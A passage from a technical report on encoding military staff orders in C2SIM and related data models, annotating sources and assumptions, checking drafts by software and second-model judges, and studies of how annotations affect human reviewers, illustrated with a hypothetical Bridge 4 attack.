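The core has three parts. One defines the structure of messages, another defines the information that systems exchange before a scenario starts, and the third defines the content, mainly actions and entities. Actions include tasks and events, where an event is a named moment that other statements can refer to. Entities include actors, which can perform tasks, issue orders and send reports, and physical objects, which cannot. 1st Battalion is an actor and Bridge 4 is a physical object, so an order that gave Bridge 4 an attack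 task would break the model's rules, but an order that gave the task to the wrong battalion would not.

The core contains nothing specifically military, because its designers also had police and emergency services in mind. Two extensions add the military content. The Standard Military Extension (SMX) adds the sides in a conflict, codes for types of unit and equipment, and a fuller observation report. The Land Operations Extension (LOX) builds on SMX and mainly adds plans. A plan consists of phases, which can contain smaller phases for lower headquarters. A phase starts on an order, at the end of another phase, or when a particular event occurs.

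Phases could represent part of the response to a failed assumption. A staff could define the loss of Bridge 4 as an event that starts a phase in which the engineers build the floating bridge. The plan would then record what to do if S5 failed, but not that T2 depended on S5. Software that started the new phase would still need an instruction to cancel the old task.

Systems exchange C2SIM messages in XML, a text format in which a named tag marks each piece of information. An XML schema lists the tags a message may contain, their order, and the type of value each one holds. According to TNO's *C2SIM Specification*, a program generates this schema from the ontology, and TNO uses the schema to write parts of its software and to test messages. The standard specifies what systems must exchange but not how they send it.

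Before anyone can order 1st Battalion to seize Bridge 4, every system needs the same definition of both. In the George Mason server, this works as follows:

1. A controller tells each system to submit the objects it knows about.
2. The systems send their definitions of units, map graphics and other objects to the server.
3. On a further command, the server sends the combined list to everyone.
4. Each system creates the objects assigned to it and replies that it is ready.
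5. The controller starts the scenario, and systems can ignore any definitions that arrive later.

Every object in the combined list has an identifier, and orders use it instead of a name. This prevents confusion when two staffs spell a unit's name differently. An officer or a model can still choose the identifier for Bridge 14 by mistake, and the error would be harder to see in a long string of characters than in a name.

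### S6 as a task

The table below encodes S6 as task T2. The simplified field names follow the pattern of the George Mason order, with the grammar's label and tasker added. They are not the tags of the published C2SIM schema. A real message would also have identifiers for the units and the bridge, and codes for some of the other entries. T1 is the battalion's march, and T3 is the tanks' crossing at 0600.

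| Field (simplified) | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Label | T2 | Assigned during encoding |
| Tasker | The brigade | Heading of the order |
| Taskee | 1st Battalion | S6 |
| What | Seize | S6 |
| Affected | Bridge 4 | S6 |
| Where | The stored location of Bridge 4 | Map or engineer record |
| Start | When T1 ends | Not stated in S6 |
| End | Not later than 0500 | S6, with the date and time zone from the heading |
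| Why | To enable T3 | Not stated in S6 |

S6 supplies only four of the nine entries. Most of the others are easy to find, but somebody has to infer the start time and the reason. The battalion leaves at 0325, which is the start of the march, but a careless writer might enter it as the start of T2. C-BML allows a time to be "unspecified", which would be more honest than a guess. The reason is optional in the George Mason order, so that field could be left empty. A model that fills in both may produce a more complete task than the officers wrote, and a reviewer could not tell the officers' decisions from the model's additions.

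Encoding the task also makes the clash between the march and the deadline easier to see, because T2 starts when T1 ends, at 0500, and must be finished by 0500. In the prose order, the two times are in different sentences, and neither sentence gives the attack's start time.

The "why" field can hold the effect a task should achieve or the other task it supports. A battalion commander who reads "to enable T3" knows what the task is for and, if the bridge is gone, could look for another way to get the tanks across. The field does not record why the brigade chose Bridge 4 over a crossing to the north, or why it thinks one battalion is enough. A reviewer needs those reasons to judge whether the task is sensible.

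### S1 as a report

The next table shows S1 as a report. The patrol's parent unit, the times and the grade are invented. The right-hand column shows where each field comes from, because the example combines C2SIM with an older data model and would not be a valid C2SIM message.

| Field (simplified) | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Message number | Created by the software | C2SIM message header |
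| Sender | 1st Battalion | C2SIM message header |
| Receiver | The brigade | C2SIM message header |
| Type of message | Inform | C2SIM message header |
| Observed | One enemy company at Bridge 4 | C2SIM report content |
| Time of observation | 1750 | Report content, simplified |
| Time of report | 1800 | Reporting data in JC3IEDM |
| Reliability of the source | B | Reporting data in JC3IEDM |
| Credibility of the report | 3 | Reporting data in JC3IEDM |

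S1 gives only one of the two times, when the company "was reported" (1800), and not when anyone saw it. The ten-minute difference matters little here. If the patrol's radio had failed and the patrol had reported four hours late, the difference would matter a great deal, and a draft with only one time would not show it.

The sender of a report is not necessarily its source. In this example, a patrol saw the company and the patrol's battalion forwarded the report, so the header names the battalion. The table has no field for the patrol, and a description such as "watched for ten minutes in failing light" would have to go in as text. An officer who wants to know how far away the patrol was, or whether it counted the vehicles, has to ask the battalion or find the patrol's own message.

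The header is still useful for provenance. Besides the fields in the table, it has a conversation number that links related messages, such as a question and its answers. According to GMU C4I and Cyber Center's *C2SIM Server Reference Implementation Documentation*, the George Mason server also assigns its own number to every message it receives and includes that number in its logs and in the copies it sends out. If the brigade received S1 through this server, an officer could find out when it arrived, who submitted it and exactly what the message contained.

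This record covers whole messages. An order with 300 claims is one message, so every claim in it has the same sender and number. The header therefore cannot replace the links from individual claims to their sources.

A message header can be complete without identifying the sender or receiver. The standard does not prescribe a format for these two fields, and the documentation advises coalitions to agree on unique names. A small program that comes with the server, mainly as an example for developers, enters "ALL" in both fields and sets the message type to "Inform". A staff that measured traceability by counting completed fields would overrate this program's messages.

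### Annotations that already have a field

The reliability and credibility fields in the table come from the Joint Consultation, Command and Control Information Exchange Data Model (JC3IEDM). The Multilateral Interoperability Programme, a group of nations that wanted their command systems to share data, developed the model before C2SIM existed. C-BML took much of its structure from it. *An Object-Oriented XML Schema for the MIP Joint Command, Control, and Consultation*, by Gerz, Loaiza and Chaum, presents the reference XML schema that became part of version 3.0.

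JC3IEDM links reported information to a REPORTING-DATA record, which describes the information's source, quality and timing. The record has separate codes for the source's reliability and the information's credibility, much like the letter and number of the Admiralty code, but its credibility values are different.

Another code in the record marks information as reported, inferred, predicted, planned or assumed. These categories are close to the ones used for the six statements in the Bridge 4 excerpt. S1 would be reported, S4 inferred or predicted, and S5 assumed. If a drafting tool set this code correctly, a reviewer could search the data for every assumption instead of guessing from the grammar of the sentences. But the code only marks S5 as an assumption and does not connect it to T2.

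Implementations may use only part of a data model. Pullen and colleagues describe moving their server from an earlier BML format to C-BML. The only change to reporting data they describe is that a report could now give a relative time, such as ten minutes after the march ends, as well as a clock time. Their paper does not discuss the codes for reliability and credibility.

Schade and Hieb's grammar for reports has a slot for certainty, but their grammar for orders does not. The omission makes sense if an order is only a set of instructions, but a staff product also contains the beliefs that led to those instructions. When only the instructions get fields, the officers' doubts about those beliefs can be lost.

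C2SIM's fuller observation reports are the natural place to record certainty. In their account of C2SIM, Pullen and colleagues say SMX added these reports to carry more complex information about forces, but they list no fields for reliability or credibility. Before adding any, a developer should check the exact schema version the systems use. OpenC2SIM distributes both a composite schema, version 1.0.1, and a trial version for CWIX 2023, and George Mason's documentation refers to another for CWIX 2022. If one system put the certainty of S1 in an existing field and another put it in a new one, the two values could differ and nobody would know which to believe.

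### Judgements, assumptions and intent

Orders can include some judgements about the enemy. In the George Mason order, the enemy's most probable course of action has the same fields as a task, so S4 could become "enemy company, withdraw, from Bridge 4". The position of this entry shows that the staff thinks withdrawal is the most likely option, but not how likely it is. If the enemy has four options, the most probable one may have a chance of only 40 per cent, which is less than "probably" means on ODNI's scale. The entry also has no field for the analytic confidence behind the judgement or for its source, the patrol that heard engines, so the encoded version of S4 would look more definite than the original sentence.

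The George Mason order represents assumptions less well, with one optional text field for all of them. Pullen and colleagues note that this field belongs only in a plan, not in an order. By the time the commander signs an order, the staff should have confirmed or replaced its assumptions. The staff cannot do this for S5 before the battalion leaves, so if the brigade follows the convention, the order will omit S5 just as the battalion starts to act on it.

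The commander's intent is also free text. It describes the purpose of the operation and the situation the commander wants at the end, so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan no longer fits. Parts could go into fields, because "the brigade's tanks are across the river by 0700" names a unit, a place and a time. The rest would be difficult to encode. A list of verbs and slots has no obvious place for a statement that speed matters more than keeping the battalion together, which tells subordinates how to choose in situations nobody has foreseen.

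S2 and S3 do not fit neatly either. The load limit in S2 could be encoded as a physical property of Bridge 4, if the schema in use has a suitable field. The encoded order keeps the route, the departure time and perhaps the arrival time from the march calculation in S3. It omits the speed of 24 km/h, which the battalion does not need to carry out the order, so a reviewer who wanted to redo the calculation would have to find the speed elsewhere.

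### Adding the missing annotations

Developers can extend C2SIM by creating a new ontology that imports the core and any extensions they need, then adding their own classes and properties. The core stays unchanged, so two groups can work on separate extensions at the same time. If the groups use the same name for different things, someone has to resolve the conflict by hand when combining the extensions. C2SIM's developers expected a SISO support group to review proposed extensions for such conflicts.

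An annotation extension for the Bridge 4 example might look like the following sketch, which is not part of the core, SMX or LOX.

| Proposed field | Entry for T2 |
|---|---|
| Statement | T2 |
| Source | The paragraph of the division's order that assigns Bridge 4 to the brigade |
| Likelihood | None, because T2 is an instruction |
| Analytic confidence | None, for the same reason |
| Depends on | A1 (Bridge 4 can carry tanks at 0500) and A2 (the enemy company has gone) |
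| Who wrote this annotation | The drafting model, not yet checked by an officer |

A1 and A2 would be objects with their own labels, and each could hold the rest of its assumption record. Software could then follow the labels from A1 to T2 when the pilot reports that the bridge is down. The last field matters because the other entries look the same whether an officer or a model supplied them.

The labels work well for tasks, units and places, which already have identifiers, but would work less well for free text. If the commander's intent is one field with six sentences, an annotation can refer only to the whole field, unless the staff first splits the text into numbered claims.

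Adding fields to the order can also cause problems for recipients, because a partner's command system that does not know the extension may reject the message or ignore the new fields. George Mason's server adds another risk because it can translate orders and reports between two versions of C2SIM and two older BML formats. The documentation describes a translation of "basic data". An older format has no field for "depends on A1", so the translation would probably drop the annotation, and the battalion would receive a valid order without it.

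A staff could avoid these problems by keeping the annotations in a separate file that refers to the labels in the order. Partners would receive an ordinary C2SIM message, and the brigade's reviewers would see both files. The staff would also not have to send allies its doubts about their reports. But the separate file has to specify which version of the order it describes. If a fragmentary order, which changes part of an order already in force, moves the deadline for T2 to 0530 and keeps the label, the old annotation would still be attached to T2 and refer to a bridge that has to stand at 0500.

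## Checking an annotated order by machine

Once a staff has encoded its order, software can run six kinds of check before an officer reads it. The checks differ in how much a failure proves. A file that fails schema validation certainly breaks the format, but a second model flagging a citation is only a reason to open the source. The table lists the checks from most to least conclusive and matches each to the Fort Polk errors it might have caught. These matches are estimates, because the section chiefs found the errors themselves.

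| Check | What a failure shows | Fort Polk errors it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | The file breaks the format. | None, unless a unit designation has an impossible form |
| References | A name is missing from the trusted list. | Invented control measures, designations of units that do not exist |
| Consistency | Two entries cannot both be right. | Inverted phase lines |
| Recalculation | A result does not follow from trusted inputs. | Time-distance errors |
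| Simulation | The plan failed against one simulated enemy. | Any of them, if the error changes the simulated battle |
| Second model as judge | A model finds that the passage does not support the claim. | A wrong unit designation, if the cited passage names another unit |

### Format, names and consistency

For T2, the task to seize Bridge 4, schema validation would reject a missing taskee, a date in the wrong format or a verb that is not on the list. It would accept a deadline of 0530 instead of 0500, because both are valid times. Some drafting tools restrict the model to text that keeps the file valid. Every draft then passes validation, so a pass confirms only that the tool works.

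A reference check compares every unit and control measure in a brigade's draft with those in the division's order. A brigade also adds its own control measures, so the software needs the brigade's list as well, and the drafting model must not be able to write to that list. Otherwise the model could invent "Phase Line Copper", give it coordinates and use it in three tasks, and all three references would pass the check. The captains' Modern War Institute article on the Fort Polk rotation recommends that brigades have a single source of truth and a version-control process before they adopt AI. A reference check depends on both, because an old unit list would cause false alarms and hide real errors. Even with a current list, the check will miss a real name used in the wrong place, such as 2nd Battalion in a task meant for 1st Battalion.

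Consistency checks compare entries with each other. A rule requiring every attack to last some minimum time would flag T2, whose start and deadline are the same. Another rule could compare the fires annex with 1st Battalion's movements and flag artillery fire on the bridge at 0510, when the battalion should be there. A command-relationship rule would check that the brigade still controls each unit it gives a task to. If the division takes back the engineer company at midnight, this rule would flag a brigade task sending the company north at 0200.

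Software can detect inverted phase lines by comparing the sequence in which the battalion's route crosses them with the scheduled crossing times. If the battalion is to cross Phase Line Oak at 0410 and Phase Line Elm at 0440, but the route reaches Elm first, the program can flag the conflict but cannot tell whether the names, the times or the route are wrong. If the model has swapped the two names throughout the file, along with their coordinates, the entries will agree, and only a comparison with the division's map overlay will expose the error.

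### Recalculating the march

According to S3, 1st Battalion leaves at 0325 and covers 38 km at 24 km/h. Suppose the source cited for the distance is a movement table that does list 38 km. But the staff made the table before the division closed a road, and the current route overlay gives 46 km.

| Source of the distance | Calculation | March time | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement table cited in the draft | 38 ÷ 24 × 60 | 95 minutes | 0500 |
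| Current route overlay | 46 ÷ 24 × 60 | 115 minutes | 0520 |

The battalion will be twenty minutes late even though the file is valid, the citation opens, the cited table supports the figure and the draft's arithmetic is correct. A program that took its inputs from the draft would also calculate 95 minutes and pass the claim. It can catch the error only if it takes the distance from the current overlay.

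To arrive at 0500, the battalion could leave at 0305 or average 29 km/h. The software should report the discrepancy and leave the choice to the staff, because an earlier departure might conflict with another unit's use of the road, and the higher speed might be unsafe at night.

The program also needs a definition of "arrives". If the battalion has 120 vehicles 100 metres apart, the column is about 12 km long and takes half an hour to pass any point. The first vehicle would reach the bridge at 0520 and the last at 0550, ten minutes before the brigade's tanks are due to cross. For the whole battalion to be there by 0500, it would have to leave at 0235.

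Ordinary route-planning software should supply the distance, because language models have had trouble with maps. In *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios*, Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025) used a group of GPT-4o agents to draft parts of training orders. When the terrain was described only in text, the models often confused directions and misread the layout. The team switched to simplified map images and added a program that turns the map into a network of points and finds routes between them. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Colonel Ryan Bell, who commanded the brigade at Fort Polk, as saying that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space." *From over-reliance to smart integration* (Giabbanelli, Beverley and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends that models used in simulation work translate between specialised tools rather than replace them.

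### Running the plan in a simulation

A simulation can expose problems that no single rule covers. If the battalion arrives at 0520 and needs forty minutes to clear the bridge, the simulated tanks may have to queue on the near bank, within range of enemy artillery. But if the staff starts the scenario with Bridge 4 standing and the enemy company gone, the plan will succeed in the simulation even though it could fail if either assumption is wrong. The staff should therefore also run the plan with each important assumption removed.

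Goecks and Waytowich (2024) show in *COA-GPT* how the choice of score affects such a test. They had versions of GPT-4 write plans as lists of commands to units, then ran the plans in a militarised version of the computer game StarCraft II. They generated five plans with each version of their system and ran each plan ten times. A plan gained 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and each friendly unit that advanced across a bridge, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat across a bridge.

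The best version's mean score was 3.4 per cent below that of a human expert, but the model's plans lost more friendly units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that losses were higher because each simulated unit followed one command from start to finish, while the expert could redirect units throughout the battle. A commander who needed the force intact for a second attack might reject a plan that scored highly on this measure. The simulated enemy was also simple, with most of its units defending fixed positions. The models are now old, but simulating a better model's plans would still require a realistic enemy and a suitable score.

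### How well models write structured orders

No published study appears to have measured how accurately language models translate written orders into C2SIM. The nearest evidence comes from other formats and tasks.

In COA-GPT, the model had to write its plans in JSON, a structured text format, with one command for every friendly unit. The commands ran in the game, but the scores measure battle outcomes, not whether each command matched what an officer wanted. The template in the model's instructions shows why a reference check is useful even for text that people write. Its command for an aviation unit has the number of the infantry unit above it, and another command it uses, "move_unit", is not on the list of permitted commands. These may only be careless placeholders, but software would have flagged both.

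Hans and colleagues built a system that works mostly in the opposite direction, from structured data to prose. It drafted the part of an operation order that describes how units move. The researchers presented this draft alongside a human expert's version but did not score either.

Florea's master's thesis, *Automated Generation of Concept of Operations (ConOps) Through a LLM-Based Approach* (2026), comes closer to the C2SIM format. In it, a language model turns a written description of a spacecraft's operations into XML, and a conventional program turns the validated XML into code. Florea evaluated the tool on the structural correctness of its output and on computing time. Schema validation tests structural correctness, so a model could do well on that measure and still produce output that doesn't match the request.

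Other work describes what such systems could do. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes using a language model to extract the objectives and tasks from a higher headquarters' order. A speaker from the defence company Rheinmetall gave an ITEC talk, *Bridging AI and simulation* (2026), on connecting models to simulations to generate orders.

A staff could measure translation accuracy by giving a model old orders that officers have already encoded and comparing the two versions field by field. High accuracy per field can still leave many faulty tasks. If a model gets each field right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it will get all nine fields of a task like T2 right 83 per cent of the time (0.98⁹). An order with 40 tasks would then contain about seven with an error, and the file could still be valid. The staff should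 also repeat the test on the same orders. *Large Language Models for Modeling & Simulation* (2026) warns that results can vary between runs even when the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's choice of words, is set to zero.

### A second model as judge

None of the conventional checks can determine whether a patrol's message supports S1. A second language model can judge whether the cited passage supports the claim, but it sometimes accepts unsupported claims and rejects supported ones.

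In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as judges on 624 cited claims, all from one long report. They had altered about 60 per cent of the claims, for example by changing a date or reversing cause and effect. The judges rejected about 86 per cent of the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the plain contradictions, but they also rejected 18 to 47 per cent of the citations that did support their claims. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, yet the differences in their overall scores on factual support were within the margin of error.

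Judges with similar scores can create very different amounts of work. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14 per cent of unsupported citations and GPT-OSS-120B about 2 per cent. The table applies each model's error rates to an order with 300 citations, 30 of them unsupported.

| Judge | Bad citations missed | Good citations flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4 | 49 | 75 |
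| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 127 | 156 |

If officers read only the citations flagged by GPT-5.4-mini, they would avoid three-quarters of the reading but miss four bad citations. With GPT-OSS-120B, they would miss only one but still have to read more than half the order. These rates come from errors planted in a report on topics such as beekeeping and black holes, so a staff would have to measure its own rates. Other language models proposed the correct answers before a person reviewed them, which may make the judging models look more accurate than they are.

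Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five automatic judges on the same cited answers. The judges marked from about 3 to 18 per cent of citations as unsupported, and much of the difference came from strict judges rejecting good citations. Among three of the judges that were compared, 60 to 80 per cent of the citations that one flagged passed with another. A headquarters that reports "97 per cent of citations supported" therefore has to name the judge it used.

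Goo and colleagues propose setting the judge's threshold with citations that people have labelled. The staff collects n citations known to be bad, has the judge score each one for support, and sorts the scores from low to high. To catch a share c of bad citations, the staff finds the score in position k = (n + 1) × c, rounded up, and flags every citation at or below that score. With 50 known bad citations and a target of 90 per cent, k is 46. On average, the rule will catch at least 90 per cent of new bad citations if they resemble the labelled ones.

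That condition is hard to meet. When the researchers set the threshold with easy examples, in which the cited passage was the wrong part of a paper, the check caught only 37 per cent of harder ones. A staff that practised on citations to the wrong document would have the same problem when a draft cited the entry for Bridge 14 instead of Bridge 4.

*LegalCiteTrust* (2026) compared a model judge with a legal expert on citations in Chinese legal research reports and found a kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges tested by Leung and colleagues scored lower, at 0.58 to 0.70 on factual support. Laws and court cases may be easier to check because lawyers word them precisely, and parts of a military order could be easier to check for the same reason.

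*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge on four sets of citations. It scored a supported claim higher than an unsupported one 73 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It returned no usable score for 15 per cent of the sampled items. Software should send such cases to an officer, because a program that flagged only negative verdicts would let them through.

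### Errors the drafter and the judge share

The judge's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the drafting model's mistakes. Suppose 15 claims in a draft are wrong. If the judge misses 10 per cent of errors in general, the staff might expect one or two to get through. But if the judge tends to misread the same abbreviations and tables as the drafter, it might miss half of these errors, and seven or eight would get through.

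Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of their ten judges, where 0 would mean no linear relationship. Even at this seemingly low correlation, they estimate that the ten judges provided only as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for correlated measurements gives the same figure: 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge did better than the whole panel, because the weaker judges made the same mistakes and outvoted it.

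Using a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models specialised for such decisions. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model, even when they reasoned at greater length. A judge from another developer is still a sensible choice, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, shared substantially more errors.

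These studies compare models that answer or grade the same questions, but they don't measure how often a judge accepts the errors of a model that drafts military orders. A staff could measure this by collecting its own drafting model's mistakes and checking how many the judge catches. It should also give the judge the complete source document, not just an extract the drafter chose.

When a conventional program can test a claim, for example by dividing 46 by 24, its result is better evidence than agreement between several language models, because the program does not share their weaknesses.

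### A valid order with the wrong intent

Suppose the commander explains the attack at the map while a tool records him. Early on he says, "I don't want the enemy using that bridge again." Ten minutes later he says that the point of the attack is to get the brigade's tanks across by 0700. The model then drafts the commander's intent from the transcript: "The purpose of the operation is to deny Bridge 4 to the enemy."

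The staff has corrected the march time, and the order now passes every check. The schema accepts any sentence as the intent because the intent is a text field. Bridge 4 exists, and no times, places or command relationships conflict. In the simulation, 1st Battalion takes the bridge and the tanks cross. The intent cites the commander's remark about the enemy using the bridge, and the second model correctly finds that the remark supports the intent.

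At 0530 the enemy counterattacks, and the battalion commander doubts he can hold. He reads the intent and blows up the bridge, which denies it to the enemy for good and leaves the brigade's tanks on the wrong side of the river.

A "why" field reading "to enable T3" might have warned him, but that field is optional, and a model that had the intent wrong could have filled it in with the same mistake. The surest check is for the commander, or somebody who was at the map, to read the sentence. The captains want brigades to forbid AI from writing the commander's intent unless a person explicitly validates it. They also write that headquarters lose the intent in ordinary staff work every day, so an order written by hand needs the same check.

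### A signed record beside the order

A staff that keeps its annotations in a file alongside the order can structure that file with PROV, a general model for recording where things came from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published PROV in 2013.

PROV has three basic kinds of object. An entity is a thing, such as a message, a claim or one version of an order. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that is responsible for an entity or activity. The table shows how PROV could record the correction to S3.

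| Part of the record | Entry for S3 |
|---|---|
| Entities | The movement table, the route overlay, S3 version 1 (38 km), S3 version 2 (46 km) |
| Activities | Drafting at 2140, correction at 2205 |
| Agents | The drafting model, the plans officer, the movement officer |
| What each activity used | Drafting used the movement table. The correction used version 1 and the overlay. |
| What each activity produced | Drafting produced version 1. The correction produced version 2. |
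| Who was responsible | The model drafted on behalf of the plans officer. The movement officer made the correction. |

Each version is a separate entity, so old annotations do not carry over automatically. When a fragmentary order changes T2, the staff creates a new version, which has none of the old links until someone checks them and adds them. "Used" shows only that the movement table was an input to the drafting, not that it influenced the text.

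Assumptions need a new relation because PROV's own relations describe how an entity came about, while T2 depends on the bridge standing even if nobody thought about the bridge's condition when writing the task. The staff can store the assumption as an entity and define a "depends on" relation linking T2 to it. PROV allows such extensions, but other organisations' software will not act on the new relation unless its developers add support for it.

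An officer can then sign the record digitally. Software calculates a hash, a short string that changes if even one character of the record changes, and uses the officer's private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the corresponding public key can check whether the signature matches the record. If the record also contains the hash of the order, the signature ties the annotations to that exact version of the order.

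A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the record since it was signed, and that the signer had access to the private key. It doesn't prove that the key's owner used it, since an officer might leave a smart card in a shared computer where someone else could sign with it. It also doesn't prove that the signer read the record or that anything in it is true. If the movement officer had signed version 1 of S3, the signature would have been valid even though the distance was wrong.

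The signature also doesn't show that an order is the latest one. Someone could resend yesterday's order with its valid signature, so the battalion has to compare the version number with the brigade's current list. The signature would be more informative if the officer signed a specific statement, such as "I compared the distance in S3 with the route overlay at 2205." The officer could still sign it without looking at the overlay, but a reviewer would know which check the officer claimed to have made.

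## What annotations do to human reviewers

An officer who signs the statement "I compared the distance in S3 with the route overlay at 2205" may never have opened the overlay. Experiments can show whether annotations lead people to make such comparisons, and whether people find more errors as a result. Researchers have measured four outcomes that are easy to confuse.

| Outcome | What it would mean for the Bridge 4 order |
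|---|---|
| Time | How long the section chiefs spend on the draft |
| Errors found | How many wrong claims they catch, and how many right ones they reject |
| Stated trust | How far they say they trust the model or its text |
| Actual reliance | Whether they let a claim stand or change it |

Reviewers' stated trust, reliance on the draft, review time and error detection can change in different directions. An officer might write on a questionnaire that he distrusts the model but still leave its draft unchanged, or he might finish in half the time because he has stopped looking for errors.

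The evidence comes from outside the armed forces. In the main experiments, online workers, students and NASA researchers checked material such as news summaries, sums and texts about Mars.

### Time spent checking

Readers check a short, exact citation faster than a citation to a whole document. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) compared a system that cited whole documents with one that selected passages before writing and cited only those. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged whether the cited text fully supported what each system had written.

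| Type of text | What the system cited | Cited text per sentence (tokens) | Time to check | Sentences fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Whole documents | 844 | 47 seconds | 89.3% |
| Summaries | Selected passages | 75 | 22 seconds | 79.9% |
| Answers to questions | Whole documents | 2,153 | 59 seconds | 87.6% |
| Answers to questions | Selected passages | 48 | 35 seconds | 94.4% |

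Checking took 53 per cent less time for the summaries and 41 per cent less for the answers. The cited text shrank far more, and for the answers it was 45 times shorter. Checking time fell less than length, apparently because the checker also has to understand the sentence and compare it with the source. Some workers may also have skimmed the long documents.

In the summaries, the short passages failed to support one sentence in five, compared with about one in nine for whole documents. Slobodkin and colleagues often found the missing details beside the cited words. A reviewer who sees only those words will reject some good claims or have to open the document.

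This early result comes from a model that is now old, and it measures only how long checking took. The workers' own verdicts determined which sentences counted as supported, so the experiment cannot show whether people who checked faster also missed more errors.

### Errors found

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) measured speed and accuracy together. Highlighted Chain of Thought (HoT) is a way of prompting a model to show which facts it is using. The model repeats the question with the important facts marked, then writes its answer and marks where it uses them. Software turns the marks into coloured highlights.

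Sixty-three undergraduate and graduate students judged whether a model's answers were right. The researchers chose 120 highlighted answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong, and made a plain version of each by removing the highlights. Each student saw ten answers, either all highlighted or all plain, and had up to two minutes for each. Students could not use scratch paper.

| Version | Average time | Right answers judged correctly | Wrong answers judged correctly |
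|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 47.26 seconds | 84.48% (±20.28) | 54.83% (±30.13) |
| Plain | 62.38 seconds | 78.82% (±28.26) | 72.21% (±21.99) |

With highlights, the students took nearly 25 per cent less time and recognised more of the right answers, but they also accepted 45 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with 28 per cent in the plain version. The gap between how often they accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones shrank from 51 percentage points to 39, so the highlights did not help them tell the two apart.

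The gain on right answers is also less certain than the loss on wrong ones. If the ± figures are standard deviations between students and the two groups were about the same size, chance could easily explain a gain of six points, but much less easily a loss of 17.

Nguyen and colleagues recorded the verdict as "incorrect" when a student ran out of time, which may exaggerate both differences. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. This would have raised their score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones.

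Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still help overall, because models are usually right far more than half the time. They estimate a reader's accuracy over a whole set of answers as

P = M × C + (1 − M) × I

where M is the share of answers that are right, C is the reader's accuracy on right answers and I is the reader's accuracy on wrong ones. Averaged over their sets of questions, this estimate is about three points higher with highlights. The formula gives the same result for both versions when the model is right about 75 per cent of the time, and it favours highlights above that level.

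Overall accuracy is a poor guide for an order, however, because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. If reviewers reject a correct load limit, the engineer has to check it again, but if they accept a wrong one, a tank could end up in the river. Suppose an order has 300 claims, 15 of them wrong, and the reviewers perform like these students. With highlights, they would reject fewer correct claims (about 44 instead of 60) but accept more wrong ones (about 7 instead of 4). Overall accuracy would rise because most of the claims are correct, but three more errors would reach the battalion.

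### Stated trust

Citations can raise trust even when readers do not look at them. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people through an online research platform in March 2024. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group.

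The researchers found the citations by searching Google for pages related to the finished answer, so even the valid ones did not show where the answer came from. Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 87 saw random web addresses taken from other people's questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both increases over no citations were statistically significant, but the difference between one citation and five was not. An increase of about 0.4 on a ten-point scale is small. It is also less certain than the published tests suggest, because the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent, although someone who trusts one answer will probably trust the next.

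Readers trusted answers with random citations 0.27 points less than answers with valid ones, after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other differences between participants. The experiment leaves open whether random citations raise trust compared with no citations. According to the abstract, they do, and the statistical model puts answers with random citations about 0.13 points above answers with none. But the paper's only direct test of this comparison used answers whose random citations participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference could be due to chance.

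Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10 per cent. Even this figure overstates how much they verified, because "checked" meant holding the mouse over the citation number to see the web address, and nobody recorded whether they read the page.

People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues connect this with the idea that trusting someone means no longer monitoring them. But the correlation does not show whether doubt led people to check or whether seeing the address made them doubt the answer. Participants who had checked a random citation did not rate later answers significantly lower. This habit would be worrying in a headquarters, because an officer who finds a false citation in one paragraph has good reason to suspect the others.

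More detailed annotations can lower trust. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that splits a model's answers into claims and matches them with claims from the source papers. It shows which claims in the answer have no match and lists relevant claims the answer left out. For the Bridge 4 estimate, such a list might include the message about newly laid mines.

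Twenty-six scientists and research engineers at NASA each edited two model-written texts of about 300 words, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface. The texts discussed four papers on Mars exploration that the participants did not know well. In the ordinary interface, they could click on a sentence to see its source passage, so the experiment compared detailed annotations with simpler ones and did not test text without annotations.

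To check the draft, participants had to question a chatbot about the papers. The annotations were on the chatbot's answers, and the draft had none in either interface. In a staff tool, the annotations would be on the order itself.

| Measure | Ordinary sources | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
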